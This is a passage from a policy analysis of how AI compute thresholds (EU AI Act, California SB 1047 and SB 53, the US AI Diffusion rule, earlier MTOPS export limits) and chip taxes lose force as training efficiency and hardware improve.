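Reviews of later increases reached similar conclusions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the government had not adequately justified the rise to 85,000 MTOPS, because the government's report to Congress did not address all the military uses that the newly exempt computers would allow. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded the same about the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. That increase relied on a forecast that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. The trade publication IT World Canada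 reported later that year that this had not happened, so the government had raised the limit for machines that hardly any companies were selling yet.

#### Waiting for Congress

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days.

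The licence limits did not have the same waiting period, so they rose sooner than the notification levels. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS, "effective immediately" according to GAO, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 for about another half year. During that time, the seller of a 20,000-MTOPS server no longer needed a licence but still had to give notice and wait for objections.

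At the pace the civilian limit was rising, a new level was already about 30% behind by the end of a 180-day wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in the act for fiscal year 2001, which reduced the lag to about 9%. *Export Controls: Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (GAO, 1999) faulted the reporting that Congress received, and by GAO's account the later reports were no better. A waiting period gives legislators time to object, but they also need adequate analysis to object well.

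#### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

The limits applied to each machine separately, which turned out to be a worse problem than the level at which they were set. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that performed above the limit. Ten machines of 20,000 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical speed of 200,000 MTOPS, more than even the 2002 limit, but none would have needed a licence under the limit of August 2000. Slow connections between the machines waste some of that speed. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* by then included clusters of easily available workstations in its definition of a high-performance computer.

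GAO also called MTOPS itself an "outdated and invalid" measure. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which adds up the speeds of a machine's processors after giving each a weight:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × speed of each processor)

Speed here means 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which are used in specialised scientific supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The main licence limit was now 0.75, which a machine reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second with ordinary processors and at 0.83 trillion with vector processors. Under MTOPS, ordinary business servers had scored like supercomputers, so governments had to raise the limit with each new generation of servers. The new measure separated the two kinds of machine better, but buyers could still link computers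 that were each below the limit.

Training thresholds avoid this weakness, because a run of 10^25 operations is the same size whether it uses one machine or ten. But Hooker complains that nobody has justified 10^25 or 10^26, and GAO made much the same complaint about 85,000 and 190,000.

### The European Commission's duty to update

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, so updates are not entirely at the Commission's discretion (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments to consider. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions the same two and adds that benchmarks and indicators of model capability should supplement the threshold.

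Neither passage specifies whether the threshold should rise or fall, or whether the aim is to keep capability constant, keep cost constant or cover the leading models. "State of the art" suggests tracking the leading models, which means raising the threshold. Under this wording, an official could defend almost any change, or no change at all, because the Commission judges when one is necessary.

The procedure is fairly quick by European standards. The Commission would use a delegated act, which lets it amend certain parts of a law without the full legislative process. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's early document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)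 also mentions that further thresholds could be added alongside the existing one.

#### The argument over 10^25

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 started the public discussion of the EU AI Act's compute threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold already, but that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first development favors raising the threshold, and the second favors lowering it. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* pointed out that raising it would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, which followed criticism from former central banker Mario Draghi and US Vice President JD Vance, while lowering it would acknowledge DeepSeek's achievement.

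Over the following months, most of the pressure was to raise the threshold. In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models issued a joint statement asking for a higher compute threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They were not asking for lighter regulation, since they also wanted regular reviews of the code and a much larger staff for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

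France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported this at the end of July in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, adding that experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had helped to lead work on the code, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. (Article 52 already has a limited one.) The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law, presumably because it could change the threshold by itself, whereas a legislative package would have opened it to negotiation.

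Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, also ran a pool of experts on how to classify general-purpose models. One of the resulting reports was the study by Erben and colleagues that recommended an immediate increase to 10^26. By the autumn of 2025, two of the largest member states, several drafters of the code and a study published by the Commission's own scientists all supported revising the threshold, most of them in the same direction.

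The Commission still did not act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. That is an odd choice if these are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, because the Commission would have to rely on them while the threshold was out of date. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, though tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

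The EU had a convenient opportunity to update its threshold in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package meant to simplify the law and ease its introduction. The Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that the package changed. It shows no such mark in Article 51, and in late November it still gave the threshold as 10^25. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of a delegated act or of a consultation on a draft. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes a meeting on 18 November between the Commission and member states that covered recent technological developments, but he reports no discussion of the threshold. The next such meeting is due in early March.

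The politics may also have changed. In 2025 the loudest demands were for less regulation. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and an open letter that Uuk summarises called for full enforcement of the rules on frontier models. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, including their compute use. Raising the threshold would now be harder to present as a routine update, even if the workload argument for it is as strong as before.

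#### Changing a number through guidance

One European compute figure did change quickly. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all. The draft figure was 10^22 when the Commission consulted on the guidelines in April 2025, and the final version in July raised it tenfold without needing any parliament's approval. The trade-off is that the guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

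The same guidelines contain a relative threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so its threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. The threshold rises with the original model's training compute, so nobody has to update it as models grow. It also lets a company do more retraining on a large model than on a small one before it takes on a provider's duties.

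#### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can regulate a capable model below the threshold without changing the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, which lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the computing used, the tools the model can access, its autonomy and its number of users. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

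Once designated, a provider has the same extra duties as one above the threshold. After six months, it can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The Commission still has to learn that such a model exists. Read literally, Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But the Commission's FAQ explains the duty to notify in terms of the compute threshold, and a developer below it could plausibly claim it did not know its model was among the most advanced.

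In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents and commission independent evaluations, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that refuse, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The Office said it would still rely mainly on informal technical discussions with companies. The Commission does not appear to have announced the designation of any model below the threshold so far, so it is unclear how long a designation would take or how much evidence it would need.

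### California's two update clauses

SB 1047 would have delegated the decision to California's Government Operations Agency. The agency would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models. A new Board of Frontier Models, with members from industry, the open-source community and several fields of safety research, would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. If the agency missed the deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until it acted.

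The bill would also have required the agency to look at how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, at similar thresholds in federal law, and at the views of academics, companies and others. The first consideration is unusual because it would have linked the compute threshold to evidence of danger, a link GAO repeatedly looked for in the export limits. But there would have been little evidence in the early years, and the agency would have had no power over the cost test.

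Governor Newsom did not think the clause solved the problem. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, he wrote that a law that left out small, specialised models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. An agency that can reset a compute threshold can only partly address the first objection, and it can't address the second, because a compute figure doesn't show how people will use a model.

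SB 53, the law he signed a year later, has a much weaker mechanism. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It reports to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change the definitions. If the first report arrives on time and a bill passes in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

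The instructions to the department are more precise than those in the EU AI Act. The definition should apply to models at the frontier of development, so the threshold would normally rise over time. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. These criteria favour counting operations over testing capabilities.

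### A threshold tied to open models

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 had the most original update mechanism. The rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also controlled model weights, which are a trained model's parameters. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most of the world outside a group of close allies. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one.

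If training compute stands for power, the rule amounts to:

control threshold = the larger of 10^26 and (compute of the most powerful open-weight model)

In January 2025 the 10^26 figure applied, because Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, had used little more than a third of that many operations. If a company had later released an open model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have risen fourfold that day, without a report to Congress or a waiting period.

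The reasoning is the same as for computer exports in the 1990s, that there is no point in controlling something buyers can get elsewhere. But GAO had complained that nobody could check whether a computer was "widely available". The rule gave availability a more definite meaning by tying it to whether a model's weights are on the internet, which is easy to check.

The mechanism would have let any developer in the world loosen an American export control by publishing a large model, including developers in the countries that the control targeted. Efficiency gains would also have made its comparison of models by training operations misleading. An open model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 could make a much larger closed model hardly worth protecting, but the control would have stayed in place because the open model used fewer operations. Comparing capabilities would have avoided this problem but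 led to arguments over which tests to use. And because the threshold could only rise, it would never have covered a dangerous model trained with little compute.

The moving threshold was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would burden companies, stifle innovation and harm relations with the countries it placed in a lower category. These objections were to the rule as a whole, and mainly to its chip limits, so the withdrawal is little evidence against the moving threshold.

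### Trigger, decision-maker and delay

| Limit | What triggers a change | Who decides | Delay after a decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports | Officials judge that faster computers are widely available | The President | None for some licence limits; 180 days, later 60, for the notification level | Six increases, 1996–2002 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission finds a change necessary | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Usually 3 to 6 months | No change |
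| SB 1047 | A yearly deadline | A state agency, with a board's approval | Set by each regulation | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | A yearly review | The legislature, on a department's advice | Usually until the next January | First report due by January 2027 |
| AI Diffusion rule | Release of a more powerful open model | Nobody | None | Withdrawn before it applied |

Formal delays in updating a threshold have a fairly small effect. If methods improve 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.3 during a three-month objection period and 1.7 during a six-month one. At 6× a year, the factors are about 1.6 and 2.4. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about where the threshold should be. But the European threshold has not changed in the three years since the political agreement of December 2023, and nearly all of that delay came before any procedure had started.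 Over three years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 at 3× a year and 216 at 6×.

American presidents moved faster partly because they faced less disagreement about whether to raise or lower the limits. Manufacturers wanted higher limits, there was a ready argument for granting them, and the people who might have wanted lower ones had no agreed measure of harm to cite. None of the limits in the table has been lowered. A legislature that wants a threshold to fall as methods improve would probably have to write the reductions into the law, because the affected companies will ask for every increase and nobody has a comparable commercial reason to ask for a cut.

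## What happens to a chip tax as efficiency improves?

Every form of chip tax slows AI less over time, because developers need less of the taxed hardware each year to reach a given capability. If training methods improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.3× a year, a developer who matches one of today's models in three years would pay about 1/59 as much under a 25% tax as the model's original developer would today. Chip sales have grown so fast that the same tax would probably still collect more money every year, so this weakening wouldn't be visible in the tax receipts.

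### A fixed charge on each chip

A per-chip tax is simple to collect, but it shrinks relative to speed with every new generation of chips. The table applies the $7,500 tax from the earlier example to three Nvidia chips: the H100 from 2022, its successor the B200, and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. The H100 speeds come from Nvidia's product page and the others from Nvidia's HGX specifications. Nvidia's advertised speeds for the two older chips assume the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation. This assumption doubles the speeds, so the table halves them.

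| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Tax per trillion FLOP/s | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Tax per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | $7.58 | 1,980 | $3.79 |
| B200 | 2,250 | $3.33 | 4,500 | $1.67 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | $1.88 | 17,500 | $0.43 |

From the H100 to the B200, the tax per unit of speed falls by 56% for both 16-bit and 8-bit training. From the B200 to Rubin, it falls by 44% for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers and by 74% for one who can use 8-bit numbers. Over the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed per chip rose about 1.7× a year.

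In its Rubin datasheet, Nvidia projects that training DeepSeek-R1 on 15 trillion tokens would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200s. A developer that would have used 8,000 B200s would need only 2,000 Rubin chips, and the tax on its cluster would fall from $60 million to $15 million. Nvidia sells these chips and calls the specifications preliminary, but there is little doubt that the number of chips needed will fall.

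The law would also have to define a chip. The datasheet for a Rubin rack lists 72 accelerators but 1,296 chips in all, including memory. A tax of $7,500 per chip would come to $540,000 for the rack if only accelerators counted, or $9.7 million if every chip did.

### A share of the price, or a charge on speed

A 25% tax adds a quarter to the price of any chip, fast or slow, so it keeps up with prices automatically. But each year a dollar of hardware performs more operations and each operation yields more capability, so the tax on a given capability falls by a factor of A × H. That factor is 3.9 a year if methods improve 3×, and 7.8 if they improve 6×.

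Efficiency gains weaken a performance-based tax less. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example costs $30 per trillion FLOP/s, so a tax of $3 per trillion FLOP/s adds 10%. After five years of improvement at 1.3× a year, the same speed costs $8.08, and the $3 tax adds 37%. After almost nine years, the tax would equal the price. The buyer's total still falls over the first five years, from $33 to $11.08, a threefold drop instead of the 3.7-fold drop without the tax.

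So a performance-based tax offsets part of the improvement in hardware but none of the improvement in methods. If methods improve 3× a year, the tax on a given capability falls by a factor of 243 over the same five years.

Suppose a developer needs $100 million of chips to train a model in a given time. Each of the three taxes starts at $25 million. The next table shows the taxes after three years if speed per chip grows 1.7× a year and methods improve 3×.

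| Form of tax | Share of chip price | Tax per trillion FLOP/s | Tax on chips for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, all three | 25% | $7.50 | $25 million |
| Per-chip | 11% | $1.53 | $0.19 million |
| Percentage | 25% | $3.41 | $0.42 million |
| Performance-based | 55% | $7.50 | $0.93 million |

The form of the tax changes the result about fivefold, but even the most durable form loses 96% of its effect on a given capability. If methods improve 6× a year, every figure after the first in the last column is one-eighth as large.

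The size of a performance-based tax depends on which numerical precision the law uses, because a chip runs at a different speed at each one. At $3 per trillion FLOP/s, the tax on a Rubin chip is $12,000 if the law counts 16-bit operations, $52,500 if it counts 8-bit operations and $105,000 if it counts 4-bit operations. On a B200, the figures are $6,750, $13,500 and $27,000. By the 64-bit measure that the Commerce Department adopted for export controls in 2006, Rubin is slightly slower than the B200, at 33 trillion operations per second against 37 trillion, so a tax based on that measure would have fallen from the B200 to Rubin.

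One remedy is to multiply a chip's speed in each format by the number of bits in that format and tax the highest result. The H100 then scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, and so does the B200. Rubin scores more than twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, because Nvidia put most of the improvement into the smaller formats. A 2024 law based on 16-bit speed would have missed more than half of the gain from the B200 to Rubin.

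### How long a constant tax delays a capability

The erosion can be restated as a length of time. Let g be the yearly growth in effective compute per dollar, which is 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 in the low case. If a capability costs C to reach today, then:

cost after t years = C ÷ g^t

A tax that multiplies the cost of training by m raises this to m × C ÷ g^t. A developer with a fixed budget now has to wait until efficiency has improved by a further factor of m:

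g^delay = m

delay in years = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose the budget is $100 million and the capability costs $390 million today. Without a tax, the developer can afford it after a year. If a tax doubles the cost to $780 million, the wait is 18 months. The delay is therefore about six months, and it happens only once. Every later capability also arrives six months late, but the gap doesn't grow, since a constant tax leaves g as it was. (This assumes that the tax doesn't change how fast methods improve.)

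Doubling the cost of training would take a very high tax, because chips are only part of that cost:

m = 1 + chips' share of cost × tax rate

If chips make up half the cost, a 25% tax raises the total by 12.5% (m = 1.125) and delays a capability by about one month. CCIA's figures imply that chips and servers make up about 62% of the cost of building a data center, which would make the delay about 1.3 months.

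Growing budgets shorten the delay further. If a developer's budget grows by a factor b each year, the effective compute it can afford grows by g × b, and the formula becomes:

delay in years = ln(m) ÷ ln(g × b)

Epoch AI estimates that hardware spending on the largest run grows about 3× a year, so b = 3 for the leaders. The table assumes that chips make up half the cost and that buyers pay the whole tax.

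| Tax rate | Cost multiplied by | Fixed budget, methods 3× | Fixed budget, methods 6× | Budget triples yearly, methods 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.125 | 1.0 months | 0.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 2.0 months |
| 200% | 2 | 6.1 months | 4.0 months | 3.4 months |
| 600% | 4 | 12.2 months | 8.1 months | 6.8 months |

A 25% chip tax would delay a leader whose budget triples every year by about 17 days. The leader could avoid the delay by raising its budget an extra 12.5% once.

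The delays would be longer than the long-run figures if hardware stopped getting cheaper. In the year to October 2026, the chip shortage held the growth of effective compute per dollar to about 1.9× (with methods improving 3×). At that rate, doubling the cost would delay a developer with a fixed budget by about 13 months. A shortage like that probably won't last for many years.

#### When the seller absorbs the tax

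A shortage also makes it less certain that buyers would pay the tax. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so production costs took about a quarter of its revenue. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,600 to produce. If Nvidia cut the price to $24,000, a 25% tax would bring it back to $30,000. Nvidia would still have a margin of more than 68% on the chip, the government would collect $6,000, and the tax would not delay the developer.

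With customers already queuing, Nvidia might pass on the whole tax instead of cutting its price, and still sell every chip. Either way, if factories are working at capacity, a moderate tax mostly changes who gets the money and leaves the number of chips about the same. A tax in one country would have more effect on the number sold there, because Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere.

H100 rents rose by about 61% in the year to October 2026, far more than a 25% tax would add, and Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled over roughly the same period. This shows that many buyers could afford higher prices, but it is poor evidence of how they would respond to a tax, because their own demand had driven the prices up.

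### What it would take to hold the cost still

To stop a given capability from getting cheaper, a government would have to raise the tax every year so that the total cost multiplier, m, kept pace with g. The next table again assumes that chips make up half the untaxed cost of training.

| Years after the start | Cost must be multiplied by | Tax rate on chips | Tax on a $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
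| 1 | 3.9 | 580% | $174,000 |
| 2 | 15 | 2,840% | $853,000 |
| 3 | 59 | 11,700% | $3.5 million |

If methods improve 6× a year, the tax would have to multiply costs by 7.8 in the first year, 61 by the second and 475 by the third. A tax at any of these levels would only keep what a dollar can achieve constant. To stop leaders whose budgets triple every year from advancing, it would have to multiply costs by about 12 in the first year and 137 by the second.

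A more modest aim would be to halve the pace, so that a dollar takes two years to gain what it would otherwise gain in one. The multipliers are then 2.0, 3.9 and 7.7, and the tax rates are about 195%, 580% and 1,340%, which are still extraordinary for an excise. At the 580% rate, the tax on a $30,000 chip would be $174,000. Smuggling would be very profitable, and officials would have to track chips about as closely as they would under an outright limit on how many a company may own.

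The rate would also need frequent revision. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other regulation needs a supermajority to get past a filibuster. But even if Congress revised the rate every year, the tax on a given capability would shrink almost fourfold between one bill and the next.

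### Receipts can rise while the brake weakens

Many supporters of a chip tax care more about the revenue than about how much it slows AI, which has been the measure so far. ITIF traces their idea to 2017, when Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to make up for lost taxes on wages.

Recent sales figures are encouraging for these supporters. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. If sales had stayed the same, a 25% tax on all of that revenue would have raised $26.9 billion, up from about $12.8 billion a year earlier. This overstates what the United States could collect, because the revenue is worldwide and includes networking equipment.

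The same figures are much less encouraging if the tax is meant as a restraint. If price-performance improved at its usual rate, buyers got 2.1 × 1.3 = 2.7 times as much computing speed as in the same quarter a year earlier. With methods three times as efficient, they got about eight times as much effective compute. Tax receipts would have roughly doubled, but the tax on each unit of effective compute would have fallen by almost three quarters.

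The tax revenue would also come from a wide range of buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the largest cloud companies spent $60.1 billion, 71% more than a year before. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as before. A finance ministry would welcome such a broad base, but a tax meant to slow the most advanced models would also fall on many buyers who aren't close to building them.

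In the Tax Policy Center article *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel agree that the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict, since a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They add that a compute tax discourages training, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

Their first argument is right about any one tax at any one time, but the claim about the tax base is only half right. Training a given model takes less taxed hardware every year. Developers have used the savings, and a great deal of new money, to train bigger models and serve more users, so the tax base has grown so far. It could shrink if developers ran out of profitable uses for extra computing, which would be a problem for a government that had come to rely on the revenue.

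People also disagree about how much money is at stake. Albrecht quotes Korinek telling the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant impact. In October 2026, CCIA estimated that tariffs on data center chips and servers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year. CCIA opposes the tariffs, so it has a reason to prefer high estimates, and the cost to the country isn't the same as the government's receipts. Even if the Treasury collected all $180 billion, it would be less than 4% of federal revenue, which is more than a little but far too small to replace taxes on wages. Gordon and Patel similarly conclude that no AI tax would do much about the national debt, and they would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

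A chip tax is better suited to a smaller purpose, paying for oversight. Faivre and Cen list this as one of three reasons to tax AI, along with correcting harm and redistributing the gains, and it needs little money compared with the other two. At the latest quarterly rate, a 0.1% tax on Nvidia's data center revenue would raise about $430 million a year, which could pay for many inspectors and model evaluations. A tax that small would not slow developers down, and its receipts would grow with the industry, helping to pay for oversight of more systems.

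#### Restraint with little revenue

The government could also keep much of the tax's restraint while collecting less revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reports that in August 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick favoured giving each company a duty-free chip import quota based on how much US production it had committed to. Under a similar rule in a trade agreement with Taiwan, a company building a plant can already import up to 2.5 times its current US capacity without tariffs, and up to 1.5 times once the plant is complete.

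A quota like this lowers a company's tax bill but still discourages purchases above the quota. Suppose a company wants 100,000 chips and may import 60,000 duty-free. With a tax of $7,500 per chip, it pays $300 million instead of $750 million, but each of the last 40,000 chips costs as much as under a full tax, so the company has just as much reason to do without them. Industry representatives told officials that a quota based on current US capacity couldn't cover what the big cloud companies were buying, which suggests that many purchases would have been above it. However, the quota would grow as American factories expanded, because it is meant to attract factories, not to slow AI.

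### The gasoline tax as a precedent

Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Consumer prices have since risen about 2.3-fold, so the tax would have to be more than 40 cents to be worth as much today. Over the same period, the average fuel economy of new cars and light trucks has risen from about 21 miles per gallon to about 27. Together, inflation and better fuel economy have cut the real tax on driving a mile in a new car by about two thirds.

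Among chip taxes, a performance-based tax is the closest equivalent to the gasoline tax. A gallon corresponds to an amount of computing, and better mileage to better training methods. If methods improve 3× a year, a fixed tax on computing speed loses two thirds of its effect on a given capability in one year, whereas the gasoline tax took more than thirty years to lose as much. Inflation caused most of the gasoline tax's decline but would matter little for a chip tax. Many governments could index the rate to consumer prices, but at 3% inflation a year that would recover very little of what a chip tax loses.

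The gas tax per mile has fallen since 1993, and slow growth in gasoline sales has also hurt the government's receipts. The money pays for roads, and since 2008 Congress has repeatedly topped up the highway fund from general revenue rather than raise the gas tax. Receipts from a chip tax might keep rising for years, so legislators would have even less reason to revisit the rate.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* compares compute taxes to cigarette excise taxes, which many states set at several dollars a pack to discourage smoking. Cigarette taxes work partly because cigarettes change little from year to year, so a state can keep the tax's effect on smokers roughly constant by adjusting it for inflation. No adjustment that simple works for a chip tax, because a chip's output becomes several times more useful every year.

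### Chips that are already installed

A tax on new chips does not apply to those already in data centers. How much this matters depends on how many new chips developers buy. Suppose that the computing speed bought each year has been growing 2.7-fold, as in the calculation for Nvidia above, and that old chips stay in use.

| Years after the tax begins | Untaxed share if purchases keep growing 2.7-fold | Untaxed share if purchases stay at the last untaxed year's level |
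|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 13% | 44% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% |

With rapid growth, the old, untaxed chips soon become a small part of the total. They matter most if the tax succeeds in reducing purchases of new chips. In the extreme case, where the tax is so high that nobody buys a new chip, all the computing in use is untaxed.

That computing would still be substantial. At the sustained speed assumed throughout, a company that already owns 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. It can do so again the next year with better methods. If the size of the largest run stopped growing, effective compute would still rise 3× a year from methods alone, compared with 3 × 4.6 = 13.8× if runs kept growing at their recent pace. Progress that would have taken one year would take:

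ln(13.8) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.4 years

If methods improve 6× a year, it would take about 1.9 years. So a prohibitive tax slows progress for as long as it lasts, while a moderate one delays everything once by a fixed amount. Even a prohibitive tax doesn't stop progress, and companies could soften its effect by moving chips from serving users to training, or by training for longer.

Owners of old chips would also receive a windfall. If a tax makes new chips 25% more expensive, buyers will pay more for used ones, and cloud companies can charge higher rents for chips on which they never paid the tax. Developers who rent chips would bear much of the tax almost at once, while those who already own large clusters would not. The tax would therefore favour the companies that had bought the most hardware before it began, including some of the leading AI developers.

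Companies would probably have time to buy more chips before a tax took effect. January's 25% duty was labelled a first phase, as Tom's Hardware notes, and by August officials were discussing a phase-in period for the next one. The tariffs proposed in November 2026 have a similarly long timetable. Mint reports that comments are due by 5 January, hearings follow on 25 January, and the final decision is due by 11 March, with up to six months after that before collection starts. If a chip tax followed such a timetable, companies could bring forward a large part of a year's purchases, limited mainly by the supply of chips.

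A yearly charge on every chip a company owns, like a property tax, would cover chips already installed, so companies couldn't avoid it by stockpiling. It would require a register of who owns which chips, while an excise only requires officials to monitor factories, ports and sales.

### Is a short delay worth having?

According to Albrecht, Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht allows that this might be right for someone who simply wants less AI. Supporters can accept the arithmetic above and still want the tax, because a few months may be valuable if people use them. The European Parliament and Council can take up to about six months to consider a change to the EU's compute threshold. Six months is also enough time to evaluate a new model or fix some of the software flaws it could exploit.

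A tax may also give defenders slightly more time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread. In the table of delays, a tax that doubles training costs delays a leader with a fast-growing budget by 3.4 months and a follower with a fixed budget by 6.1 months, so the gap between them grows by 2.7 months. The gap grows further if the leader already owns most of the chips it needs, but a follower who rents untaxed capacity abroad would narrow it.

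Opponents stress the benefits that a tax would delay. Reason Foundation argues that reducing AI use across the economy would do far more harm than good, citing medical advances, translation and engineering. But if a 25% tax delays a new capability by about a month, it delays the benefits by about a month too. Critics can reasonably argue that such a tax is too weak to do any good or that it would seriously hold back innovation, but it is hard to argue both about the same rate. The stronger objection is that the tax also raises the cost of uses that nobody wants to slow down.

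A one-month delay is a weak case for a new tax meant mainly to restrain AI development, since the tax would cost money to administer and companies would probably move some of their computing abroad. At rates high enough to gain six months or a year, the case depends on how governments would use the time and whether they could keep the tax in place. If a government repealed a tax that had doubled the cost of training, developers could suddenly buy twice as much training with the same budget. They would make up the six months as quickly as they could install the extra chips, and regulators would face half a year's progress in a much shorter time.

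## Do thresholds and taxes themselves encourage efficiency?

The delays in the last section were calculated as if a chip tax had no effect on how fast training methods improve, but it could speed up or slow down that progress. More expensive chips give developers a reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, but the search itself uses a lot of computing, so the tax makes it more expensive too. Rough estimates suggest that the two effects nearly cancel, so a tax would delay AI about as long as the simple formula implies, or somewhat longer. A compute threshold gives most developers little reason to become more efficient.

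### What energy prices did to research

In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Some of the best evidence comes from energy, whose price rose sharply in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s.

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) compared energy prices with American patents from 1970 onwards in 22 technologies. Half the technologies supplied energy, such as solar power, and half reduced its use. He measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications by Americans, so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result. He also controlled for federal research spending and for how fruitful each field was, measured by how often later patents cited its earlier ones.

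A 10% rise in energy prices increased these technologies' share of patents by about 6%, most of it in the following year. But in an average year, price changes affected patenting half as much as changes in how fruitful a field was (3.4% against 6.8%). The response also faded, apparently because good ideas were getting harder to find. Patenting in most of the technologies had peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices peaked in 1981.

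These figures come from the working paper. The published version, Popp (2002), also reports strong effects of both prices and existing knowledge. A later study by Ley, Stucki and Woerter of 18 rich countries found a smaller response, with 3.4% more green inventions when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher.

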